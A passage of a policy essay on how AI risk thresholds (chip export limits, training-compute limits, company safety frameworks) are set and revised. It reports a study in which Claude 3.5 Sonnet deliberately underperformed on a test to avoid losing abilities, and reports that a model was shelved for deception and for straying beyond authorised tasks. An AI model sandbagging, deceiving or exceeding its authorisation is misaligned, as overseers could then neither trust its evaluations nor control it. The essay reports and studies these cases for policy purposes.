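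Experts showed the effect too. In another study, 500 AI researchers worried more about being criticized for warning of an unlikely but severe AI risk than for warning of a likely but milder one, even though they were told to treat the two as equally important. Judges and lawyers considered a warning less justified if the danger had not occurred, although the person who gave the warning could not have known it wouldn't. These were reactions to imagined situations, and the differences were moderate, but the participants were much more like the people who write and judge AI rules than the students in the salting game were.

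Dismissing a warning because nothing happened is usually unfair to someone who gave a low probability. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* points out that one night without a wolf doesn't refute a 5% warning. If the boy is right about the odds each time, there is a 60% chance that ten warnings in a row will come to nothing. The chance of such a run falls below 5% only after 59 warnings. Caviola and colleagues found that warners who stated the likelihood were blamed less afterwards, which is a second reason to publish a number.

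With Y2K, Quiggin thought that fear of blame had pushed managers in the opposite direction, towards fixing everything. The two findings are compatible, because people in the studies by Caviola and colleagues were much more willing to warn when others had already done so. By 1998 nearly everybody was warning about Y2K, so a manager who proposed waiting was alone. Fear of blame may therefore delay the first warning about a danger, then make the warning hard to argue against once it is popular.

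### From households to regulators

Regulators should be less prone than people who hear a tornado siren to dismiss a warning merely because the last one was wrong. People who hear a siren have minutes to act and usually can't check the forecast, while regulators have weeks or months, can ask for the evidence behind a warning, and can find out how earlier warnings turned out. But regulators also see far fewer warnings than the students in these experiments, so a single memorable error could weigh more heavily. Apparently, no published experiment has tested how real regulators respond to a warning after a series of false alarms.

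Compliance also works differently. A family can ignore a siren, but a company that ignores an export order may face prosecution, so a loss of trust need not reduce e immediately. It can still reduce e over time, because companies that consider a rule baseless will look for ways around it and legislators may refuse to renew it. Voluntary safeguards are more vulnerable to a loss of trust, because a company that stops believing in the danger can drop them at any time.

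## How AI thresholds are set now

AI rules use three kinds of threshold: chip speed, the amount of computing used to train a model, and the finished model's performance on tests of dangerous abilities. Governments have mostly relied on the first two because officials can apply them before anyone knows what a model can do. AI companies mostly rely on tests, which measure dangerous abilities more directly but are harder to run and interpret.

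### Chip performance

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The Commerce Department rates a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers

Nvidia's H200 can perform 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 times 16, or 15,832. Like MTOPS, the unit used in the older computer export limits, TPP measures theoretical peak performance, which an exporter can calculate from a specification sheet.

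The 2022 limit applied only to chips whose links to other chips also exceeded a certain speed. Nvidia slowed those links to make the H800, which was otherwise close to its best chip, and sold it in China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the limit offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule dropped the link-speed condition and covered any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more.

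The rule also covered some weaker chips, because buyers could otherwise have combined many small ones. The Bureau added a measure for these chips called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 and an area of 200 mm² has a density of 8, above the strictest limit of 5.92. If the same performance takes 400 mm², the density is 4, and the exporter can notify the government and wait 25 days for an objection. At 600 mm², neither restriction applies. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt below a TPP of 4,800, which keeps most gaming hardware out of the rule.

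In January 2026 the Bureau relaxed its licensing policy on China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule named two such chips, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the MI325X's TPP as 20,800, which is 1% below the new limit.

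Officials seem to have drawn that line around products they had already decided to allow. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that China could buy both chips if the US government received a 25% fee, JD Supra reports. Several of the conditions protect American buyers more than they limit danger. For example, shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of those to American customers and must not delay American orders. Other conditions concern security, such as screening remote users of the chips and having an independent American laboratory test samples from each shipment.

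The H200 has practically the same TPP as the H100, which the 2022 rule had kept from China, and its memory is faster. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement, "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology." That is reasonable, but neither the fee nor the list of named products is a reason to consider a TPP of 15,832 less dangerous than before.

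The Bureau next tightened the rules in November 2026, when it issued a general rule against Chinese companies using restricted chips in data centres outside China. It had already cited reports of this in 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

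Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s. At 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, these chips would perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would take about 13 months to reach 10²⁵ operations, where the European Union's rules for the riskiest models begin, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The limit therefore allows a Chinese customer a useful amount of computing but not enough to train a leading model quickly at one site. It would be less effective against a customer that could spread its work over several unconnected sites.

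### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For most language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters the model uses at each step, multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) it learns from. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters at each step and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

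*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the main reasons for regulating compute. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of power, so they are hard to hide. A government can deny someone chips much more easily than it can deny them data or an algorithm. Computing is also easy to quantify, and a few companies dominate the supply of chips.

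Two of the four rules in the table never took effect or have ended. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes the first three rules.

| Rule | Limit in FLOP | Duties above the limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government, including results of safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Enforceable since August 2026 |
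| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶, and a cost over $100 million | Safety precautions before training and release | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Incident reports and, for developers with revenue over $500 million, a published safety framework | Took effect in January 2026 |

The US order had a lower limit, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A specialised model can be dangerous in its own field with far less computing than a chatbot needs, so a single limit for all models would have missed it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar objection to SB 1047, questioning whether a law should be based on cost and computation instead of a system's actual risks. But a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute limit.

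In November 2026 the Commerce Department also formally cancelled most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it had never enforced. The rule would have required licences to export the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The European limit has the strongest enforcement. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as a systemic risk unless its provider shows that it is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit as a systemic risk.

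The Commission can change the compute limit without new legislation, and governments have pressed it to do so. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher limit to spare local companies, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a way for providers to contest their designation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made a review of the limit a priority for the year but set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk, which compute is supposed to indicate. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a new number in April 2026. The EU amended the AI Act later that year, but the limit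 of 10²⁵ appears to have survived.

Compute is also harder to check than supporters of compute thresholds suggest. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to confirm them. Outsiders can estimate the compute used to train a model like V3 because DeepSeek published the model's size and how much data it was trained on, but most leading American companies don't publish this information.

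### A fixed number errs in both directions

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. The table applies those rates to an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

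| Compute needed halves every | Fall in a year | Needed after two years | Time until under 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 47 months |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 27 months |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 17 months |

The middle row is close to the threefold annual fall that people often assume, which gives 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. At that rate, if a regulator sets a limit at 10²⁶ because of a particular danger, models with the same ability will fall below it almost at once, and below the EU's lower limit after little more than two years.

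DeepSeek's V3 is an example of this. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. V3 came out 21 months later, did better on most standard tests and took about a sixth as much compute, as expected if the compute needed halves every eight months. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, the chips that Nvidia had adapted to the 2022 export limit. A model at least as able as GPT-4, which had alarmed many people in 2023, had therefore been trained within both the American chip limit and the European compute limit.

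The rate has probably risen since. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, 2026) used OpenAI's records to show that its models' error in predicting text had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. That can't be converted directly into a saving of compute, because OpenAI may also have been using more compute. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of running a model that reaches a given test score was falling about 13-fold a year. That estimate includes cheaper chips and price cuts, so the rate for training compute is probably lower. If the training compute needed for an ability did fall 13-fold a year, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 6 × 10²³ two years later.

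A fixed limit also catches more and more models that are far from the most capable. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used for leading models doubles about every six months, or 64-fold in three years. Many companies can now reach a limit that only one or two could reach in 2023. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2024, and none known to exceed 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 passed 10²⁶ a few months later. Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026 observers expected tens more models to pass 10²⁵ within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028.

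These two errors call for opposite corrections. If the EU wants to regulate only the world's leading models, it should raise the limit, as France and Germany asked. If it wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, it should lower the limit as training becomes more efficient. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which supports raising the limit, but a model that could help make a weapon doesn't become safer when a more capable one comes out.

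An early draft of SB 1047 would have covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common tests as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This standard would have stayed fixed as the compute needed to meet it fell. However, developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it. The legislature dropped the idea before passing the bill.

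### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit lab, made the broadest case against these limits. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. For example, she cited much smaller models that outperformed Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023, within a year. She also wrote that many ways of improving a model, such as letting it work through a problem at length or use other software, are "completely ignored by compute thresholds" because they add nothing to training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos found several techniques with this effect, including using an existing model to help train a new one.

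Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. They would use it only as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely, and would choose safeguards based on tests of what a model can do. Unlike test results, compute is known to the developer, at least roughly, before training begins, so a regulator can ask for precautions during training and have testers ready when the model is finished.

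The reply answers Hooker's point about false alarms better than her point about misses. When a filter flags a harmless model, the developer pays for some unnecessary tests, but when it misses a dangerous one, nobody tests that model. A pure filter should therefore have a low limit. By the cost-loss rule, if a closer look costs $2 million and would lead to safeguards that prevent a quarter of a $200 billion harm, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm exceeds 0.004%, or one in 25,000.

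The European limit both filters models and places lasting duties on their developers, who must assess and reduce risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The heavier the duties a law imposes above a limit, the stronger the case for raising that limit, but a higher limit will miss more of the models that are dangerous.

### From a threat to a safeguard

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that links tests of dangerous abilities to safeguards. The names differ, but the steps are similar. Biological weapons are the clearest example.

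1. The company describes a threat. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets its "High" level at a model that gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. It compares that help with the tools available in 2021.
2. Staff test the model. They usually start with written questions that a computer can mark, then have specialists probe the model, and sometimes run trials to see how much it helps people.
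3. They allow a safety margin. Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each level that it considers critical, so that a warning comes before the danger. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level.
4. Somebody decides whether the model has reached the level. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.
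5. The company applies safeguards, such as filters on dangerous answers, bans for abusive users and better protection against theft of the model. OpenAI requires them before release at its "High" level, and during development at the more serious "Critical" level.

OpenAI now compares its models with a fixed 2021 baseline, which avoids the weakness in its reasoning about GPT-2, when it compared each model with the one before. But the same framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, so the level of protection can still fall.

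The margin in the third step has to cover everything that might happen before safeguards are ready. Suppose that a score of 70 on some test marks real danger, that scores rise by 3 points a month, and that the company tests every two months and needs four months to build safeguards. Suppose also that its tests understate a model's ability by 8 points. The alert should then come at

70 − 3 × (2 + 4) − 8 = 44

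If scores start to rise by 6 points a month, the right alert level drops to 26, and many harmless models will reach it. When progress is faster, a company therefore has to accept more false alarms, test more often or build its safeguards in advance.

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic measured its safety margin in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. The company would test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and would design the warning signs so that a model would still be safe after a sixfold increase.

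The frameworks also depend on which threats each company chooses to describe. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and left the issue to its ordinary usage rules. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The companies had access to much the same research on persuasion, which suggests the choice depends on judgement as much as evidence.

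### Saturated tests and weak attempts

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can't show which is better. Suppose one model gets each step of a technical task right 97% of the time and another 99.5%. On a 40-question test they would average about 39 and 40 correct answers, and a few lucky guesses could reverse their order. But in a project with 100 steps and no chance to correct mistakes, the first would succeed 5% of the time and the second 61%, a large difference that the saturated test would hide.

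Many biology tests and the British government's longest hacking tasks are already saturated, and harder tests take specialists months to write.

Low scores can mislead too. Testers have to draw out what a model can do, which specialists call elicitation. A model may fail because a question was badly worded, because it lacked a tool such as a search engine, or because the tester stopped after one attempt. A determined user with months to spare may do better. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, studied techniques that people can add to a finished model. Most of the techniques improved results on the relevant tests as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. One of the stronger techniques alone would exceed the sixfold margin in Anthropic's first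 policy.

A model may also hold back on a test. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) let models read a document stating that high arithmetic scores would lead developers to remove some of their abilities. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then gave more wrong answers, and its written reasoning showed that it did so deliberately. The experiment was artificial, and arithmetic is harmless. But every capability threshold depends on the score reflecting the model's best effort, and a low score alone can't show that the model tried its best.

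### Showing danger and ruling it out

A single success can show that a model is able to do a task, but showing that it can't takes much more evidence. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all 20 attempts. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, and at that rate somebody who could try 50 times would be almost certain to succeed at least once. Even after 200 failures, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, which would give the same person a 53% chance of at least one success.

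A low score on biology tests used to be good evidence that a model was safe. Models now score too high to be cleared this way, but a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. A framework therefore has to specify what a company must do when it can neither show that a model is dangerous nor rule it out. Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards in that situation in 2025. If its rule had required proof of danger first, it could have released the same model with weaker ones.

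Either choice makes one kind of error more likely, and a company can make the choice without announcing it. "The model has not been shown to reach the threshold" and "we have shown that it does not" sound alike in a press release. Outsiders can tell them apart only if the company publishes what its tests could have detected, along with how many attempts the model had and what help it got.

### Rules rewritten in 2026

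Companies can rewrite their frameworks at any time, and often have. Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, dropped an earlier promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A promise that a company would break under competitive pressure isn't worth much, but the change also removed the most definite consequence of crossing one of Anthropic's thresholds.

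OpenAI moved in the other direction after problems with its own models. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules and was pausing some training for two weeks. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the rules that followed. Staff must now make a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a model is safe. The company reviews each model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. This addresses a gap in frameworks that focus on release, since a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it.

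In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, according to Reuters (2026), *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The reported problems were with the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities, so neither a compute limit nor a test of biological knowledge would have detected them. The delay was short, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The decision is good evidence that an internal test can stop a release, but outsiders can't tell whether the standard was set at the right level, because OpenAI has not published a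 score that GPT-6.1 missed and GPT-6.2 met.

Anthropic's most important threshold of 2026 was for AI models speeding up the development of better models, which would leave companies and governments less time to test each model and prepare for the next. The threshold applies if the company either observes such acceleration or expects it. In an amended filing for its stock-market listing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

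Five days earlier, METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on access to the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. In a separate review, METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

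METR's estimate is the better evidence because METR is an outside group with no model to sell. It still has two weaknesses. AI does best on well-specified tasks, so progress on vaguer research problems may have been slower. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster, so readers can't repeat the calculation. Anthropic's filing is harder to interpret. Securities law punishes false statements to investors, which is a reason to believe the filing, but investors may also welcome news that a company's progress is speeding up.

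A threshold based on expected progress can take effect before the danger arrives, unlike one based on tests of current models. But it depends on a forecast made by the company whose work it restricts. In August, according to METR, Anthropic had underestimated its own acceleration.

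## How thresholds should be revised after an error

Officials who find that a threshold is wrong seldom have enough evidence to say what it should be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. People who accept that both risks exist still disagree about what to do.

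### Restrict mainly after demonstrated harm

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who analysed the election deepfakes of 2024, distrust probabilities as a basis for AI policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that neither method works for an AI catastrophe, so estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They also argue on moral grounds that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

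The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* favors investing mostly in resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. Examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and paying for AI-assisted security tests of hospitals and schools. The paper does not rule out precaution, but says it needs a stronger justification when it burdens people who did not cause the harm, when less restrictive options exist, or when officials bypass normal lawmaking.

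Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of unexpected inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have for years found flaws on a scale that no person could match, and anyone can download one. Defenders got more out of them than attackers did, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in the internet's rough early years, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. The history is good evidence that a freely available tool can end up favouring defenders, but it is little help in predicting how much damage attackers will do first.

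### Prepare before proof

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never publicly explained why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure, and there is no record of an unprecedented harm until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine times before it broke apart during launch. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, although that doesn't show that everyone who asks for evidence is stalling.

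"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes a milder remedy than its comparison with tobacco suggests. It separates substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. It argues that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to pass process rules at once, because they produce evidence. It lists 15 examples of process rules, including registering models, reporting incidents and commissioning independent risk assessments. By its count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them as of February 2025, and the United States one.

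The cost-loss rule supports this distinction, since a cheap measure is worth taking at a much lower chance of harm than an expensive one. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible, because at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork. Their argument is convincing for registration but less so for repeated outside assessments. Process rules also prevent nothing by themselves, and somebody still has to decide what evidence would justify a restriction.

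### Commit in advance

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, described one way to decide when safeguards are needed in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). If a model has a specified dangerous ability, the developer delays release or further training until specified safeguards are in place. People who expect the ability soon can expect safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive are agreeing to little more than some tests.

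Karnofsky's example of a threshold is unusually specific for a claim about danger. It concerns a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. An ideal trial would include a control group with the same resources but no model. Since nobody can run that trial, testers use easier tasks and leave a margin for error.

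*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) said that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence. It also proposed a blueprint to match possible developments, such as a new ability or a demonstrated harm, with responses. Transformer's *What would evidence-based AI policy* pointed out that this closely resembles if-then commitments. Narayanan was one of the paper's 17 authors, so these camps overlap. Casper and colleagues called the blueprint's milestones "unworkably vague", which is fair, because they include no measures or dates.

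Precise commitments have run into another problem, which is that it can be unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic and led the 2026 revision of its safety policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a model would visibly cross. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but can't persuade others that it is high. Anthropic had been in that zone on biological weapons for more than nine months.

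### Speed, reversibility and cost

Narayanan and Kapoor, Casper and colleagues, and Bommasani and colleagues all support more transparency and incident reporting. They disagree about whether to restrict a product before it has done harm.

People draw opposite conclusions about early restrictions from how fast AI abilities spread. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects an expensive AI ability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a restriction delays the spread by a few months at most, so governments should concentrate on defence. Someone who favours early action could answer that defenders need those months, but a delay is worth little unless they are ready to use it. The release of Claude Mythos to selected organisations gives both sides some support. A rival model matched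 Mythos on one hacking test within weeks, when most of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unpatched.

The camps also fear different irreversible harms. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that each new technology will permanently expand the government's power over what people may build and publish. Supporters of early action worry about mass casualties, or about a dangerous model that its developer has published and can't recall. Both worries are reasonable, which is a reason to consider how easily officials could reverse a particular restriction. A limit on who can use a hosted model takes minutes to lift, so it should require less evidence than a licensing system for every developer.

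All of these policies have drawbacks for someone. Restricting a model burdens its developer and its mostly harmless users. Resilience spares the developer, but hospitals, schools and small businesses then have to find and repair their own weaknesses, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government has been bad at helping them. Karnofsky worries that a careful company may hold back alone and fall behind a careless one. The Carnegie Endowment piece therefore includes an escape clause that lets a developer drop its commitments if a rival without any is about to overtake it. The clause protects careful companies, but it also lets the least careful company set the standard the others follow.

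### Seven rules for changing a threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that governments be able to replace a threshold's measure as well as update its number. The US computer limits show why. Congress had written the MTOPS unit into law, and updating the number was not enough because, as Lewis points out in *H200*, buyers could combine weaker chips that each fell below the limit.

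Ball would regulate the companies at the frontier instead of individual models. He observes that many thresholds failed to cover the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to extra training at the end. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that conventional measures of company size would miss important developers such as DeepSeek. Ball's proposal can avoid that problem by selecting companies based on the work they do, but a regulator would still need some way to tell which companies are at the frontier.

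The table compares seven rules for revising a threshold.

| Rule | Error it reduces | Error it may worsen | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | False alarms that outlast the evidence | Misses, if the limit lapses too soon | Companies block renewal, or officials renew without looking |
| Scheduled review | Both, when the facts have changed | Misses between reviews | A developer releases a model just after a review |
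| Automatic indexing | Errors caused by an outdated number | Either, if the index follows the wrong trend | Whoever picks the index favours certain products |
| Emergency tightening | Misses | False alarms | A government punishes a company it dislikes |
| Equal evidence for loosening and tightening | Both | Misses, where danger is hard to test | A developer withholds the data needed to tighten |
| Independent measurement | Both | Misses, if testers lack time or access | A developer picks lenient testers, or officials use tests to stall a release |
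| Published scoring of past claims | Both, over several years | Misses, if fear of a bad score deters warnings | A forecaster pads the record with easy predictions |

When a rule expires, a weaker one should normally replace it, such as a duty to report instead of a licence requirement, so that a deadlocked legislature doesn't remove all protection at once. Expiry also doesn't remove what people built to comply. The weak encryption modes of the 1990s stayed in web servers for years, so a rule should name who has to remove whatever was built to comply with it.

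How often a threshold should be reviewed depends on how fast the relevant ability is growing. If the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as Britain's AI Security Institute estimated, it grows almost sixfold between annual reviews but only about 1.6 times between quarterly ones. Anthropic (2026) now promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months. A year-long laboratory trial can't be finished between such reports, so frequent reviews will have to rely on quicker and less realistic tests.

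Automatic indexing removes the wait for each revision and the chance to lobby over it. But somebody has to choose which trend to index to. Indexing to the growth of the leading models would raise a compute limit over time, while indexing to the efficiency of training would lower it.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a scientific panel can alert regulators to a risky model that the numerical limits have missed. This is a much more restrained way to handle emergencies than the American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026, which came without public evidence. An emergency power would be safer if each order expired after, say, 30 days unless officials published their evidence or showed it to an independent panel.

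Under an equal-evidence rule, reopening a decision takes equally strong evidence whether the change would tighten or loosen restrictions. Suppose officials put the chance that a model is dangerous at 2%. A test result that is five times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one raises the chance to about 9%. A result that is five times as likely from a harmless model lowers it to 0.4%. Either result is strong enough to reopen the decision. The cost-loss rule already accounts for a catastrophe being worse than a needless restriction by setting a low break-even chance. Requiring stronger evidence before loosening, as some people would, counts the same harm twice. Gathering equally strong evidence for loosening still takes more work, because ruling out an ability requires far more testing than showing it.

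Independent measurement matters most when a company would otherwise decide whether a rule applies to it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites a New York AI law that left this decision to the regulated companies, and calls the danger "widespread null compliance". Outside testers can also catch honest mistakes, as METR did when it found that Anthropic had understated how much its progress was speeding up.

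Almost nobody scores past claims for accuracy. Aitel's *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI* asked the US government to study which earlier controls had worked before it wrote new ones for AI. Anthropic has promised to publicly grade its progress towards its safety goals. That is useful, but the company is grading itself, and it is grading plans rather than forecasts of danger. A proper record would also include reassurances and harms that nobody forecast.

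### Moving the goalposts

Changing a rule as a model approaches its limit looks like an attempt to avoid following the rule. Anthropic faced that accusation in February 2026 over changes to its old policy, which included a commitment to pause, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers thought the company had broken its word, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that Anthropic had made an unconditional promise conditional.

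Karnofsky answers that the policy always allowed for revision, though he accepts that Anthropic let people think it was binding. He wants critics to judge each change on its merits. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he also argues that the old version was distorting the company's judgement. If Anthropic had found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or pause unilaterally, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the model had not crossed it. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. Karnofsky has an interest in defending the change, but his account is unusually direct testimony that a severe penalty can bias the measurement that triggers it.

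*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that developers should keep the promises they would have made a few years ago. In 2020, for example, they might have promised to pause if an AI system appeared to deceive people. Systems have since done so, so under the proposal developers should pause. This guards against gradually getting used to danger, but it also gives old fears priority over everything people have learned since. By the same reasoning, the United States should still be guarding computers with 195 MTOPS because it considered them dangerous in 1991.

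A better test of the reason for a change has two parts: whether the opposite finding would have moved the limit in the opposite direction, and whether the new limit would still have caught the known harms. Evidence about what a technology can do may pass both parts. Lost sales fail the first, since no company asks for a stricter limit because its sales are good. The 25% fee on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China also fails the first part as a reason for changing the limit. A convenient change can still be correct, but it needs some other reason.

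Anthropic's revision was partly justified. The company learned that its tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous. This finding supports the revision because clearer results would have been a reason to keep the old thresholds. Its other main argument, that pausing alone would achieve little, may be true, but it concerns how to respond to danger rather than whether a model is dangerous. It can therefore justify changing what a company does after a model crosses a threshold, but not moving the threshold or denying that the model has crossed it.

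Companies could avoid much of the suspicion by first publishing whether a model had reached the old threshold, then separately defending whatever they did about it. Anthropic's new risk reports partly do this, because they assess the level of risk without triggering an automatic pause. However, companies can more easily ignore a finding that has no fixed consequence.

### One claim, revised twice

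The claim "This model is dangerous for cyber security" is too vague to test. The table turns it into a threshold for a hypothetical model, then revises the threshold after two hypothetical errors. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Part | First version, January 2027 | After a false alarm | After a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of people who take over a simulated company network in five days. The limit is a gain of 20 percentage points. | Same, but staff defend the network | Adds the cost of taking over an undefended network. The limit is a threefold fall. |
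| Comparison tool | Best free tools on 1 January 2027, including fuzzers and downloadable AI models | Same | Same |
| Actor | IT worker who has never hacked anything | Same | Adds experienced criminals |
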